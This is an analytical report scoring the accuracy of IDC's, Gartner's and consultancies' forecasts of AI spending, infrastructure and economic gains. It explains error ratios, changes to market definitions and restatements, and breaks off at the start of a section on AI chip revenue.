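# How accurate government and consultancy forecasts of the AI market have been

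## The kinds of forecast and how to score them

Governments, consultancies and market-research firms have published numerical forecasts of artificial intelligence for about forty years. They have forecast how much buyers will spend on AI, how large a country's AI industry will grow, how many organisations will use AI and how much it will add to economic output. Officials use these forecasts when deciding how urgently to act on AI and how much to spend, so their accuracy matters outside the technology industry.

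Recent forecasts of AI spending were mostly too low, while claims about economic gains were mostly either too high or impossible to check. Spending exceeded forecasts because a few very large companies kept enlarging their plans. Minton (2025), writing for the market-research firm IDC, reported that a wave of investment in AI infrastructure led the firm to raise its forecast of worldwide IT spending in 2025 for seven months in a row. Economic gains are harder to judge because each estimate depends on a comparison with an economy without AI, which nobody can observe.

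### Four kinds of number

A spending forecast estimates how much buyers will pay vendors in a given year. In May 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that the world would spend $2.59 trillion on AI that year, 47% more than in 2025.

A national target is a figure that a government commits to reaching. In 2017 China's State Council set a target for the country's core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. A government can help meet its own target by subsidising AI firms, buying their products or widening the official definition of the industry, so meeting the target is weak evidence of foresight.

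An adoption forecast predicts the share of firms or workers that will use AI, or of products that will include it, by some date. *The AI Supercycle* (Whalen, 2026), a slide deck by IDC's chief product and research officer, forecasts that traditional subscription software will shrink to less than 1% of business applications by 2031, as AI agents and products with AI features replace it.

An estimate of GDP gain is the difference between projected GDP with AI and projected GDP without it, which is the baseline. The best-known is the accounting and consulting firm PwC's figure of up to $15.7 trillion in 2030. Many such figures are potential estimates of what AI would add if firms adopted it widely, not predictions that firms will. A low outcome therefore does not refute them, which makes them easy to publish and hard to score.

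### How forecasters build them

Market researchers start from sales. Gartner (2026) says it analyses the sales of more than a thousand vendors across hardware, software and services, and does further research to fill the gaps. Analysts build a database of market sizes from this and project each line forward.

The extension relies on judgement, and in AI it depends on a small number of buyers. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) attributes 86.7% of AI infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2025 to cloud companies and other digital service providers. IDC's analysts had expected a slowdown in late 2025 and early 2026, but dropped that expectation when vendors and buyers reported growing order pipelines. In *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), IDC told investors that the spending plans of the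 largest cloud companies were the most reliable leading indicator of near-term demand. A forecast based on those plans will probably miss an upturn or downturn that the companies have not yet announced.

Consultancies have no sales figures for the future, so they assume AI's effects and multiply to get a total. One common approach is to list uses of AI, value each and add up the values. McKinsey did this in 2023 for 63 uses of generative AI and arrived at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Another approach starts with the productivity gain for a worker who uses AI on suitable tasks, which BCG assumed in its estimate of the UK's AI opportunity. According to its method note, BCG chose one gain for off-the-shelf tools and another for sector-specific systems, and varied both by sector. It drew on more than 175 sources, including some of its own cases and publications.

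Such estimates multiply several inputs, so modest errors in the same direction compound. Suppose, for illustration, that AI can help with 40% of work, that half of workers use it and that it raises their output on that work by 20%. The gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4% of output. If each input is a quarter higher, the gain nearly doubles to 7.8%, and readers cannot detect such errors from the final figure alone.

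The most elaborate method feeds such assumptions into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for households, firms and governments in which prices adjust until supply meets demand in every market. The modellers run it with and without AI and report the difference. For its 2030 figure, PwC built an "AI Impact Index" with the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The index scored product lines on five criteria, including how far AI could improve quality, personalise the product and save consumers time. PwC then converted the results into inputs for its model. For a later project, *Value in motion*, PwC began with workshops in which experts wrote stories about possible futures. The team then turned each story into numbers, using peer-reviewed studies or historical parallels where possible, and chose high, medium or low values from the range to fit the story.

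These models work out the consequences of their inputs across an economy, but they do not test the inputs. Even if the equations are sound, a reader will usually learn more about whether a GDP estimate is plausible from the assumed productivity gain and adoption rate than from the model.

### Why the AI market has no single size

Spending forecasts are based on real invoices, which makes them look more solid than this, but firms disagree about which invoices to include. Each firm sets its own market boundary, the list of products and buyers it counts as "the AI market", and for 2026 these boundaries produce figures that differ by a factor of more than 60.

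Gartner's $2.59 trillion forecast is among the widest. Infrastructure makes up 55% of it, including servers, network equipment, chips, rented computing capacity and devices such as phones and PCs. IDC's July forecast of $497 billion covers only servers and storage systems that run AI. Gartner (2026) also published a narrower forecast in July, of $64 billion for AI models and the platforms for building with them. An even narrower Gartner (2026) forecast expected customers to spend $42 billion on renting AI computing from cloud companies, $23.3 billion of it to run models and $19 billion to train them.

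Gartner's wide total adds up vendors' revenue, so it can count a purchase more than once along the supply chain. When a cloud company buys servers and rents them to a customer, both the sale and the rent count. In The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner's AI Spending Forecast*, John-David Lovelock, the analyst in charge of the forecast, says, "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection." GDP includes only the value added at each stage, so dividing Gartner's total by world GDP would overstate AI's share of the economy.

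Lovelock also explained that the rental line leaves out servers a cloud company keeps for its own products. These earn no rent, so Gartner does not track that use. It counts revenue from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for instance, under email and office software.

Including devices raises a forecast's total considerably. The Next Platform removed phones and PCs from Gartner's September 2025 forecast, which cut the total for that year from $1.48 trillion to $1.09 trillion. About a quarter of the forecast "AI spending" was therefore on personal devices with AI-capable chips, and many of the buyers presumably wanted a new phone rather than AI.

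Software raises a similar problem. In IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024), an application counts as AI-enabled only if the AI is "central and critical to the function of the application". Gartner's boundary appears looser. The Next Platform's *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending* describes products moving into the AI count once they gain AI functions, even minor ones. If that is right, the total can rise without any buyer spending more, when a vendor adds an assistant to a product its customers already pay for. IDC's total for all AI spending in 2026, given in Whalen's slides, is $940 billion, a little over a third of Gartner's.

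Gartner's and IDC's figures are close when they cover similar categories. In its November edition, Gartner put 2026 spending on AI-optimised servers at $527.6 billion, 6% above IDC's figure for servers and storage, of which storage is a small part. Gartner's total for all IT spending in 2025 is $5.58 trillion, or $4.28 trillion without communications services. IDC, which leaves telecoms out of its IT figure, had $4.25 trillion. The two firms' estimates of overall spending are similar, but they define AI spending differently.

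| Size in 2026 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $2,596 billion | Services, software, models, and infrastructure including chips and devices | Gartner, May |
| $1,432 billion | The infrastructure part of that total | Gartner, May |
| $940 billion | Infrastructure, platforms, AI-enabled applications and services | Whalen, April |
| $528 billion | AI-optimised servers | Gartner, November |
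| $497 billion | Servers and storage that run AI | IDC, July |
| $64 billion | Generative models and AI development platforms | Gartner, July |
| $42 billion | Rented AI computing capacity | Gartner, August |

The row a policymaker uses from a forecast can matter more than the forecast's accuracy. Sales of models, the products that most AI safety rules address, make up $33 billion of Gartner's May total, or 1.3%, so doubling them would barely change the total.

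### Scoring a forecast

The basic measure is the error ratio:

error ratio = outcome ÷ forecast

A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low, and a ratio below 1 means it was too high. The ratio works better than a percentage error, which treats underestimates and overestimates unequally. If the outcome is twice the forecast, the percentage error is +100%; if it is half the forecast, the error is −50%, although the forecast was off by the same factor both times.

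Averages of raw ratios suffer from the same fault. Take one forecast with a ratio of 2 and another with a ratio of 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests a habit of forecasting too low where there is none. The remedy is to take the logarithm:

log error = log₂(error ratio)

In base-2 logarithms, "twice" becomes +1 and "half" becomes −1, and the two cancel. Any base would work, but in base 2 each unit is one doubling.

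Neither measure allows for time. To be wrong by a factor of two after ten years is a smaller failure than to be wrong by a factor of two after one. The horizon, the time between a forecast's publication and the year it describes, enters through the third formula:

yearly growth error = (error ratio)^(1/horizon) − 1

Suppose a market starts at size B and a forecaster expects it to grow at a yearly rate f for h years, reaching B(1 + f)^h. If it actually grows at a yearly rate a, it reaches B(1 + a)^h. Dividing the actual size by the forecast size cancels B and leaves ((1 + a)/(1 + f))^h. The h-th root of that ratio, minus 1, is the proportion by which the actual yearly growth factor, 1 + a, exceeded the forecast one, 1 + f. This is not quite the same as the difference in percentage points between the two rates.

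In an invented example, a firm says in 2021 that the AI software market is worth $100 billion and will reach $200 billion in 2025. That is a compound annual growth rate (the constant yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the last) of 18.9%. In 2026 the firm reports that the market reached $320 billion in 2025.

- The error ratio is 320 ÷ 200 = 1.6, so the forecast was too low.
- The log error is log₂(1.6) = 0.68, about two-thirds of a doubling.
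- The horizon is four years, and 1.6^(1/4) − 1 = 0.125. The market outgrew the forecast by 12.5% a year: it grew by 33.7% a year against the expected 18.9%, and 1.337 ÷ 1.189 = 1.125.

Now suppose that the 2026 edition also changes the figure for 2021, from $100 billion to $125 billion, because the firm has begun to count AI features in office software. A later change to a past year's figure is called a restatement. To compare fairly, we raise the old forecast in the same proportion, to $250 billion. This assumes that the added products would have grown at the rate the firm expected for the rest. The error ratio falls to 1.28, the log error to 0.36 and the yearly growth error to 6.4%. Nearly half of the apparent error came from the change in what the firm counted. Anyone who compares two press releases without checking the figures for the starting year will miss this.

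The plain ratio is enough for a forecast published in September about the same calendar year, because the third formula turns a small miss over a few months into an absurd yearly rate. Adoption shares cannot exceed 100%, so the outcome can be at most 25% above a forecast of 80%, and it helps to report the gap in percentage points as well as the ratio. Most headline forecasts are a single number. Whalen's slides are a partial exception, which give IT spending growth of 9.4% in 2026 and a downside case of 5.9%. Without a range, we can measure how far off a forecaster was, but not whether the forecaster expressed the right amount of uncertainty.

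### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if it has a date, a quantity and a boundary, and if somebody later publishes the outcome.

Many well-known forecasts lack a date or a boundary, meaning a definition of what they count. McKinsey's $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year has no date, so no year's results could show it to be wrong. Executives' statements most often lack a boundary. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that spending on AI would reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade. The Next Platform's *IDC Makes Ebullient AI Spending Forecast Out To 2029* (2025) looked for market research to support the claim. Under Gartner's definition, spending in 2025 and 2026 alone comes to about $4.4 trillion, which would already make the claim look too low, but under IDC's definition of AI infrastructure it comes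 to $815 billion.

Forecasts in dollars depend on both volume and price, so a spending forecast can prove too low even if its author judged the number of machines correctly. IDC expects PC makers to ship 12% fewer machines in 2027 than in 2025, at an average price 18% higher, because AI demand is making memory chips scarce. This implies that spending on PCs will rise by about 4%. Gartner also attributes part of the growth in server spending to higher memory prices.

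Limited access makes these forecasts harder to score. IDC's public statements give only a few headline numbers, and the full forecast that The Next Platform looked at sells for $7,500. The document that sets out the definitions and method of IDC's AI spending guide costs the same, according to a reseller's listing for IDC (2025). Gartner publishes its tables for free, but those from January 2026 were less detailed than those from September 2025, so readers could no longer separate data-centre equipment from phones and PCs.

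Estimates of GDP gains from AI don't meet the last condition, because statistical agencies publish GDP but not what GDP would have been without AI. At most, one can check whether growth or productivity has changed by the amount an estimate implies.

A newer forecast shows how far a forecaster has revised its estimate, but it is not a substitute for the actual outcome. Gartner reissues its AI spending forecast every few months, and each dated edition is a vintage. In September 2025 Gartner (2025) expected spending in 2026 to exceed $2 trillion. The forecast was $2.53 trillion in the January vintage (Gartner (2026)) and $2.59 trillion in the May vintage. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November vintage, gives $2.75 trillion. That is nearly 1.4 times the September figure, which is reason to suspect that the September forecast was too low, but 1.4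 is the size of a revision and not an error ratio. The year had seven weeks to run when Gartner issued the November figure, and the same analysts produced both numbers from much the same vendors, so any mistake in their method is likely to be in both. Agreement between firms is not much better evidence of accuracy. The Next Platform expects all the forecasts to converge, more or less, as enthusiasm for spending grows.

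Revisions can also obscure changes in what a forecast counts. Gartner's November table has a row for AI agents and assistants that the May table lacked. The row is worth $30 billion in 2026, a fifth of the $150 billion increase between the two editions. Over the same months, the row for AI models fell from $33 billion to $28 billion. Gartner may have previously counted some of the new row's spending elsewhere and left some out entirely.

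Even a figure for a finished year is the firm's estimate. Gartner put 2025 spending on AI models at $14.4 billion in January 2026 and at $15.5 billion in May. In July its two lines for generative models added up to $13.0 billion, either because Gartner had restated the year or because the July lines cover fewer products. A forecast of $13 billion would have an error ratio of 1.19 by the May table and 1.0 by the July one. Company accounts and official statistics have problems too, but auditors check the accounts, statistical agencies publish their definitions, and neither comes from the firm that made the forecast.

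## Market researchers' spending forecasts against their own later figures

No auditor or statistical agency measures total spending on AI, so the closest available test is to compare a firm's old forecast for a year with the figure the same firm gave when that year came. By this test, IDC's three- and four-year forecasts were too low in all ten editions compared below. The shortfall was 7% for 2020, while the later figure for 2026 was about three times the forecast. Part of the gap arose because IDC came to count more products as AI, and its public releases allow a rough estimate of the size of that part.

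### IDC's forecasts of total AI spending

IDC updates its AI Spending Guide, which has had several names, about twice a year. The press release for a new edition usually gives spending figures for the current year and for three or four years ahead, so readers can check earlier forecasts against later releases.

The earliest forecast was the most accurate. In October 2016, IDC's *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge* put the market at nearly $8.0 billion that year and more than $47 billion in 2020. In August 2020, IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years* put that year's figure at $50.1 billion, 1.07 times the 2016 forecast.

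The August 2020 release was much less accurate about future spending. IDC forecast $110 billion for 2024, which implied growth of about 22% a year. Four years later, IDC (2024) put 2024 spending at $235 billion, which implies growth of 47% a year and gives an error ratio of 2.14.

Five editions came out between those two. IDC (2017) forecast spending of $57.6 billion for 2021, and six months later IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Cognitive and Artificial Intelligence Systems Will Grow* lowered this to $52.2 billion. IDC's *Worldwide spending on cognitive and artificial intelligence systems* (2018) forecast $77.6 billion for 2022, and the next edition forecast $79.2 billion, according to the news site IT-Online. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI Systems Will Be Nearly $98 Billion in 2023* (2019) forecast $97.9 billion for 2023.

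The next three releases, all from IDC, give later figures for those years, along with new forecasts. *Investment in Artificial Intelligence Solutions Will Accelerate* (August 2021) put spending at $85.3 billion for 2021 and forecast $204 billion for 2025. *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Will Pass $300 Billion by 2026* (2022) put 2022 spending at nearly $118 billion. *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) repeated the $300 billion forecast for 2026.

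For 2025, the comparison uses a figure calculated from IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025). It forecast $1.3 trillion in 2029 after growth of 31.9% a year, which implies about $430 billion in 2025. For 2026, the table uses the $940 billion in Whalen's slides, which IDC repeated in July.

| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast, $bn | IDC's figure when the year came, $bn | Error ratio | Yearly growth error |
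|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 2020 | 47 | 50.1 | 1.07 | 2% |
| September 2017 | 2021 | 57.6 | 85.3 | 1.48 | 10% |
| March 2018 | 2021 | 52.2 | 85.3 | 1.63 | 18% |
| September 2018 | 2022 | 77.6 | 118 | 1.52 | 11% |
| March 2019 | 2022 | 79.2 | 118 | 1.49 | 14% |
| September 2019 | 2023 | 97.9 | 154 | 1.57 | 12% |
| August 2020 | 2024 | 110 | 235 | 2.14 | 21% |
| August 2021 | 2025 | 204 | 430 (implied) | 2.11 | 21% |
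| September 2022 | 2026 | 300 | 940 | 3.13 | 33% |
| March 2023 | 2026 | 300 | 940 | 3.13 | 46% |

Averaging the log errors and converting back gives a typical ratio of 1.8. Every forecast in the table looks three or four years ahead, so longer horizons do not explain why the errors grew. IDC's expected growth rate fell from 55.1% a year in the 2016 edition to 20.1% in the 2020 edition, just before the period when its forecasts were least accurate. It then rose slowly, to 24.5% in 2021 and 31.9% in 2025.

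The ratio of 3.13 for 2026 probably overstates the error, because Whalen's total includes the infrastructure that cloud companies buy for themselves. Her slides also give a figure of $400 billion for enterprise spending on AI platforms and services in 2026. Even this much narrower count is a third more than the $300 billion IDC had forecast for the whole market, hardware included.

Several of IDC's forecasts for future years already look too low. In October 2023, IDC (2023) forecast that generative AI spending would reach $143 billion in 2027, or 28.1% of all AI spending, which implies a total of about $510 billion. In August 2024, IDC forecast a total of $632 billion for 2028. Whalen's figure for 2026 is higher than both totals. IDC raised its 2029 forecast from $1.3 trillion in August 2025 to $2.1 trillion in March 2026, an increase of about 60% in seven months.

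IDC published another edition in September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *European AI spend on track for $470bn by 2030*, reports only its European forecast, which is nearly $470 billion in 2030. That is more than IDC's August 2025 release implied for worldwide spending in 2025.

### IDC's changes to past years

The later figures in the table are still estimates. IDC published most of them months before the year ended, and the 2020 figure reflects what its analysts knew about the pandemic at the end of May. IDC rarely corrects a past year's figure in its releases, but many of them give a growth rate from which the corrected figure can be calculated. In September 2018, for example, IDC forecast $77.6 billion for 2022 after five years of 37.3% annual growth, which implies a 2017 figure of 77.6 ÷ 1.373⁵, or $15.9 billion. A year earlier, IDC had put 2017 at $12.0 billion.

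The same arithmetic works for other years. Starred figures in this table are implied by a growth rate or a percentage share.

| Spending in | IDC's successive figures, $bn |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 12.0 (September 2017), 12.4* (March 2018), 15.9* (September 2018) |
| 2018 | 19.1 (March 2018), 24.0 (September 2018), 28.1* (September 2019) |
| 2019 | 35.8 (March 2019), 37.5 (September 2019), 44.0* (August 2020) |
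| 2022 | 118 (September 2022), 121* (March 2023) |
| 2023 | 154 (March 2023), about 175* (October 2023) |
| 2025 | 307 (2024 guide), about 430* (August 2025) |

The $307 billion comes from IDC's *Predictions 2025*, an e-book that draws on the 2024 guide. All the changes in the table are upward. The only downward change in these releases is for 2016, from nearly $8.0 billion to about $7.5 billion.

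If IDC raised its figures because it found more spending of the kind it already counted, the outcomes in the first table are too low and the forecasts were less accurate than they appear. For example, using $175 billion for 2023 instead of $154 billion raises the error ratio of the September 2019 forecast from 1.57 to 1.79. If IDC raised its figures because it began counting more products, a fair comparison would also raise the old forecast, which would reduce the error.

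The success of the 2016 forecast is doubtful because IDC raised its figure for 2017 by 28% between March and September 2018, when 2017 was already over. If the whole increase came from counting more products, the comparable 2016 forecast for 2020 is $60 billion, not $47 billion. The error ratio would then drop to 0.83, meaning the forecast was too high. In 2016 IDC also forecast $18.2 billion of spending on applications in 2020, but its August 2020 release gave $14.1 billion. The original forecast of total spending was close to the later figure even though applications, the largest component, came in more than a fifth below forecast.

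### How much of the 2024 miss is a wider boundary

The most obvious possible explanation for the 2024 miss is that IDC broadened its definition of the market. Its August 2024 release counts spending on "AI-enabled applications", which sounds broad enough to include any product with an AI feature. The 2020 release didn't use that phrase. It described the market as technologies that organise and analyse unstructured information, such as text, and give advice based on it, and IDC had used nearly the same sentence in 2016.

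In 2022 IDC counted only "AI-centric" applications, meaning those that would not function without their AI component. In 2024 it counted only applications in which AI was central and critical. The AI also had to include some machine learning and either interact with users or data or represent knowledge. The two definitions are close, though IDC may have let in some borderline products by dropping the explicit condition that the application must fail without its AI.

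The $235 billion total is also too small for IDC to have switched to a broad definition. On the day in September 2022 when IDC put AI-centric spending at nearly $118 billion, it published a second release based on a separate tracker of vendors' revenue. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Spending Grew 20.7% Worldwide in 2021* (2022) put the 2022 market at nearly $450 billion because the tracker also counts applications that would work without their AI features. IDC expected that broader market to grow by a high-teens percentage each year, which would have taken it past $600 billion in 2024.

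The tracker also suggests that IDC's narrow figure for 2021 follows its stated definition. It put AI software at about $340 billion that year, of which AI-centric applications made up 12.9%, or about $44 billion. Adding the tracker's $24 billion of services and $18.8 billion of hardware gives $87 billion, within 2% of the $85.3 billion in the guide.

The change probably came a year earlier, between the August 2020 and August 2021 editions. In 2020 IDC said software made up a little more than a third of AI spending, or $17 billion to $18 billion, and all but $3 billion or $4 billion of this was applications. In 2021 software made up more than half of a larger total, or at least $43 billion. IDC said applications were about the same size as IT services, and all services together came to about $21 billion, which leaves more than $21 billion for other AI software, such as tools for developing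 and deploying models.

The "other software" category grew at least fivefold in a year, though IDC had just forecast that software in this market would grow 22.5% a year. Buyers are unlikely to have changed their habits that fast. More likely, IDC started counting development and data tools that customers were already buying.

The 2020 forecast can be adjusted for the wider market boundary. At the 22% yearly growth IDC expected, the market would have reached $61 billion in 2021, but the published figure was 1.4 times as large. If the whole difference came from the new boundary, and the added products would have grown as fast as the rest, the comparable forecast for 2024 is $154 billion. The error ratio then falls from 2.14 to 1.53, and the yearly growth error from 21% to 11%. On these assumptions, the wider boundary explains a little under half of the miss, measured in logarithms.

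Real growth above 22% in 2021 would make the boundary's share smaller, but later changes could make it larger. IDC's blog post of August 2024 mentions expanded technology coverage, and the number of use cases in the guide rose from 27 in 2020 to 42 in 2024. One of the newer use cases, AI Infrastructure Provisioning, was the largest. It covers service providers that buy servers and storage, often to rent them out. IDC also counts rented infrastructure as hardware, so the total may include both a server and the rent on it unless IDC's analysts remove the overlap.

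Hardware was about 24% of spending according to the blog post, or some $56 billion in 2024. Removing all of it is a very generous allowance, since the forecast included hardware, but the remaining $179 billion is still 1.16 times the adjusted forecast of $154 billion. IDC therefore underestimated growth as well as changing its definition of the market. A reasonable central estimate of its error for 2024 is a factor of about 1.5.

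The same adjustment makes the older forecasts for 2021 look more accurate. Measured against $61 billion instead of $85.3 billion, the September 2017 edition has an error ratio of 1.06 and the March 2018 edition 1.17. IDC's forecasts may have been fairly good when both the forecast and the year it covered came before the generative AI boom.

### AI infrastructure

IDC has revised its forecasts for AI infrastructure, meaning servers and storage that run AI, much more steeply. These forecasts come from another IDC tracker, whose stated definition hardly changes over the period.

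IDC published *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $100B USD Mark* in November 2024. Three months later, it published *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025), with an otherwise very similar text. IDC's October 2025 release was followed by Fernandez's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* (2026) and IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026). The latest IDC release is from July 2026.

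| Published | Long-range forecast | Latest spending reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $107 billion in 2028 | $31.8 billion, first half of 2024 |
| February 2025 | $223 billion in 2028 | $47.4 billion, first half of 2024 |
| October 2025 | $758 billion in 2029 | $82.0 billion, second quarter of 2025 |
| February 2026 | $902 billion in 2029 | $86 billion, third quarter of 2025 |
| April 2026 | More than $1 trillion in 2029 | $318 billion, all of 2025 |
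| July 2026 | $1.08 trillion in 2029 | $89.7 billion, first quarter of 2026 |

In April 2026 IDC put 2024 spending at $153 billion, 43% more than the $107 billion it had forecast in November 2024 for 2028. Spending reached $318 billion in 2025, which also exceeded IDC's February 2025 forecast of $223 billion for 2028. If 2028 spending only equals that of 2025, it will be 3.0 times the November 2024 forecast and 1.4 times the February 2025 one.

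The first two rows differ partly because IDC changed its figure for a period that had already ended. It put the first half of 2024 at $31.8 billion in November and $47.4 billion in February, an increase of 49%. The evidence suggests that IDC did not widen its definition of the market. Both releases cite the same definitions document, and IDC's growth rates imply that its figure for the first half of 2023 rose only from $23 billion to $24 billion. A wider definition would normally have raised that figure by more.

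Nearly all of the increase was in accelerated servers, which contain GPUs or other chips specialised for AI. Based on IDC's percentages, spending on these in the half-year was about $16 billion in the November estimate and about $32 billion in the February estimate, which accounts for $15 billion of the $15.6 billion change. IDC also raised its estimate of the United States' share of spending in that half-year from almost half to 59%. IDC's analysts appear to have missed about half of the spending on the fastest-growing product for months after buyers paid for it. Once they had the higher figure, they raised their five-year growth forecast for accelerated servers from 19% a year to 42%.

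An error in the latest known figure therefore carried through to the end of the forecast. The higher starting point raised the 2028 forecast by a factor of about 1.5, and faster expected growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

This also casts doubt on IDC's figure of $235 billion for total AI spending in 2024, published in August 2024, six months before IDC raised the infrastructure figure. The total includes about $56 billion for hardware, which is close to the old infrastructure count of about $64 billion a year. Replacing the hardware component with the later $153 billion gives a total of about $330 billion and an error ratio of 3.0 for the August 2020 forecast. This is only a rough upper estimate, because the guide and the infrastructure tracker may not cover the same purchases.

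IDC has also made a forecast that was slightly too high. In February 2026 it projected $334 billion for 2025, a year that had already ended, and in April it reported $318 billion, a ratio of 0.95. IDC's first-published figures for the second, third and fourth quarters, plus the first-quarter figure implied by its July growth rate, add up to $325 billion, so IDC must have later lowered its figure for at least one quarter. Two months of lag and a partial count caused the 5% error.

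The forecast for 2026 may prove too high by a wider margin. IDC raised it from $487 billion in April to $497 billion in July. Buyers spent $89.7 billion in the first quarter, so to reach the July forecast they would have to spend an average of $136 billion in each of the other three. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), published in September, reported GPU server sales of $87.4 billion in the second quarter. Total spending on AI infrastructure that quarter was probably higher, since it also includes storage and servers without GPUs, but spending in the second half would still have to be far higher than in the first to meet the forecast.

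### Gartner's forecast for 2025

Gartner's public figures for total AI spending allow a test over only a short period. In September 2025 it forecast nearly $1.5 trillion for that year, with three and a half months of the year left. Each later edition of the forecast gives a 2025 figure as its base.

| Edition | 2025, $bn | 2026, $bn | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,479 | 2,023 | 37% |
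| January 2026 | 1,757 | 2,528 | 44% |
| May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | 47% |
| September 2026 | about 1,800 (implied) | 2,700 | 49.5% |

The last row comes from *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels* (Gibson, 2026), which reports the total and the growth rate but no figure for 2025. The 2025 figure here is the total divided by one plus the growth rate. Measured against the January and May figures, the September 2025 forecast has an error ratio of 1.19. That is a large error for a forecast made more than two-thirds of the way through the year, but a change in what Gartner counted explains much of it.

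The 2025 total in Gartner's January 2026 table is $279 billion higher than in its September 2025 table. AI services account for $157 billion of the increase, as the estimate for them rose from $283 billion to $439 billion. Infrastructure added $81 billion and software of various kinds about $40 billion. The estimate for AI models, a category with nearly the same label in both tables, rose only from $14.2 billion to $14.4 billion.

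Gartner most likely moved existing services contracts into the AI count, since customers can't have bought an unforeseen $157 billion of consulting and other services in the last few months of 2025, when the whole category had been worth $283 billion. With services held at the September figure, the error ratio falls from 1.19 to 1.08. Infrastructure may contain a smaller change of the same kind, since Gartner's category included network equipment by May but the September figures did not list it separately.

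Gartner raised its expected growth for 2026 with every edition, along with its estimate of 2025 spending, the base for that growth. Its September 2026 release also raised the growth rates for small categories. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026), a news agency report, gives increases from 110% to 117% for generative models and from 28% to 39% for platforms for building AI applications. But these revisions cover a year or less, so they don't show how well Gartner forecasts four years ahead.

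### Limits of scoring firms by their own figures

All of these comparisons check a forecast against the same firm's later figures, so the error ratio can look small even when the firm's method has a gap. IDC's infrastructure restatement shows how large such gaps can be, and IDC corrected that one only because its own analysts found it.

The few headline figures IDC publishes can also hide errors that cancel out. In 2020 IDC expected retailers and banks to be the largest spenders on AI throughout the period to 2024. In its 2024 edition, software and information services companies had moved ahead of retailers, and the leading use of AI was providing infrastructure for others. A policymaker who used the 2020 forecast to judge which industries AI would affect first would have been misled even if the total had been right.

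IDC sells clients an 82-page methodology document for its 2025 guide. It includes a section on that year's changes to the definitions, with the information needed to tell a changed definition from a bad forecast. Without the document, outsiders have to infer the changes from shares and growth rates, as above, and their estimates are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

Market researchers can also change forecasts after publishing them. IDC (2023) published an AI software forecast on October 31, 2023, and in December replaced its figures for generative AI and for the total on the same web page. The page now gives $307 billion for 2027 and notes that the figures have changed, but doesn't show the old ones. Also in December, IDC (2023) raised its estimate of generative AI spending in 2023 from nearly $16 billion to $19.4 billion, two months after first publishing it. In October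 2024, IDC (2024) forecast $749 billion in 2028 for "AI-supporting technologies", up from the $632 billion it had forecast in August for AI spending that year. An assessment of IDC's accuracy could use either figure for 2028.

Finally, the ten rows in IDC's table are not independent tests, because neighbouring editions start from nearly the same data and the figures for 2021, 2022 and 2026 are each used to check two forecasts. All ten rows also describe one period of rising investment, so they give little evidence of how the same method would perform in a slump.

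### Gartner's forecast of business value

In April 2018, Gartner estimated that AI would create $1.2 trillion of "business value" that year and $3.9 trillion in 2022 (Gartner, 2018). This was one of the largest early forecasts about AI, but even Gartner cannot check its accuracy. Lovelock, the analyst who now runs Gartner's spending forecast, presented the figures.

Business value consisted of new revenue, lower costs of making and delivering products, and better customer experience, which Gartner defined as positive or negative effects on indirect cost. Customer experience was the largest part until 2020. Gartner expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, slowing from 70% in 2018 to 17% in 2022, then staying low for a few years.

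Gartner's figures for the business value of AI are far larger than any estimate of what companies were spending on it. For 2017, Gartner put business value at $692 billion and IDC put spending at $12 billion, so each dollar spent would have produced about $58 of value. For 2022, the ratio is 33 to 1 under IDC's narrow definition and about 9 to 1 under its broad one.

Gartner has published no outcome to compare with its $3.9 trillion forecast for 2022. A company can report its sales and total costs, but its accounts don't show the sales it would have lost without AI or the indirect costs it avoided because customers were happier. Nobody can therefore calculate an error ratio for the forecast.

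## Investment and chip forecasts against company accounts

Company accounts are a stricter test of a forecast than the forecaster's own later figures, because the forecaster can raise those figures to match the forecast by counting more products. Chip makers publish their revenue, and cloud companies publish their capital expenditure (what they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips).

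Companies can still change how they break down their total revenue. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette Kress in the spotlight*, reports that Nvidia changed how it recorded revenue by location in mid-2025 and dropped Singapore from its list. This makes sales to Singapore harder to trace but does not change total revenue.

Totals for capital expenditure also depend on which companies are counted and how leases are treated. For 2024, *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), from the blog Platformonomics, gives $251 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, including equipment acquired through finance leases. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard, gives $241 billion for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. The 4% difference is small compared with the forecasting errors below.

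### AI chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported data-centre revenue of $115.2 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) and $193.7 billion for the next (Nvidia, 2026). These fiscal years nearly coincide with calendar 2024 and 2025, so the revenue can be compared with two forecasts of the whole AI chip market, which Gartner published in August 2023 (Gartner, 2023) and May 2024 (Gartner, 2024).

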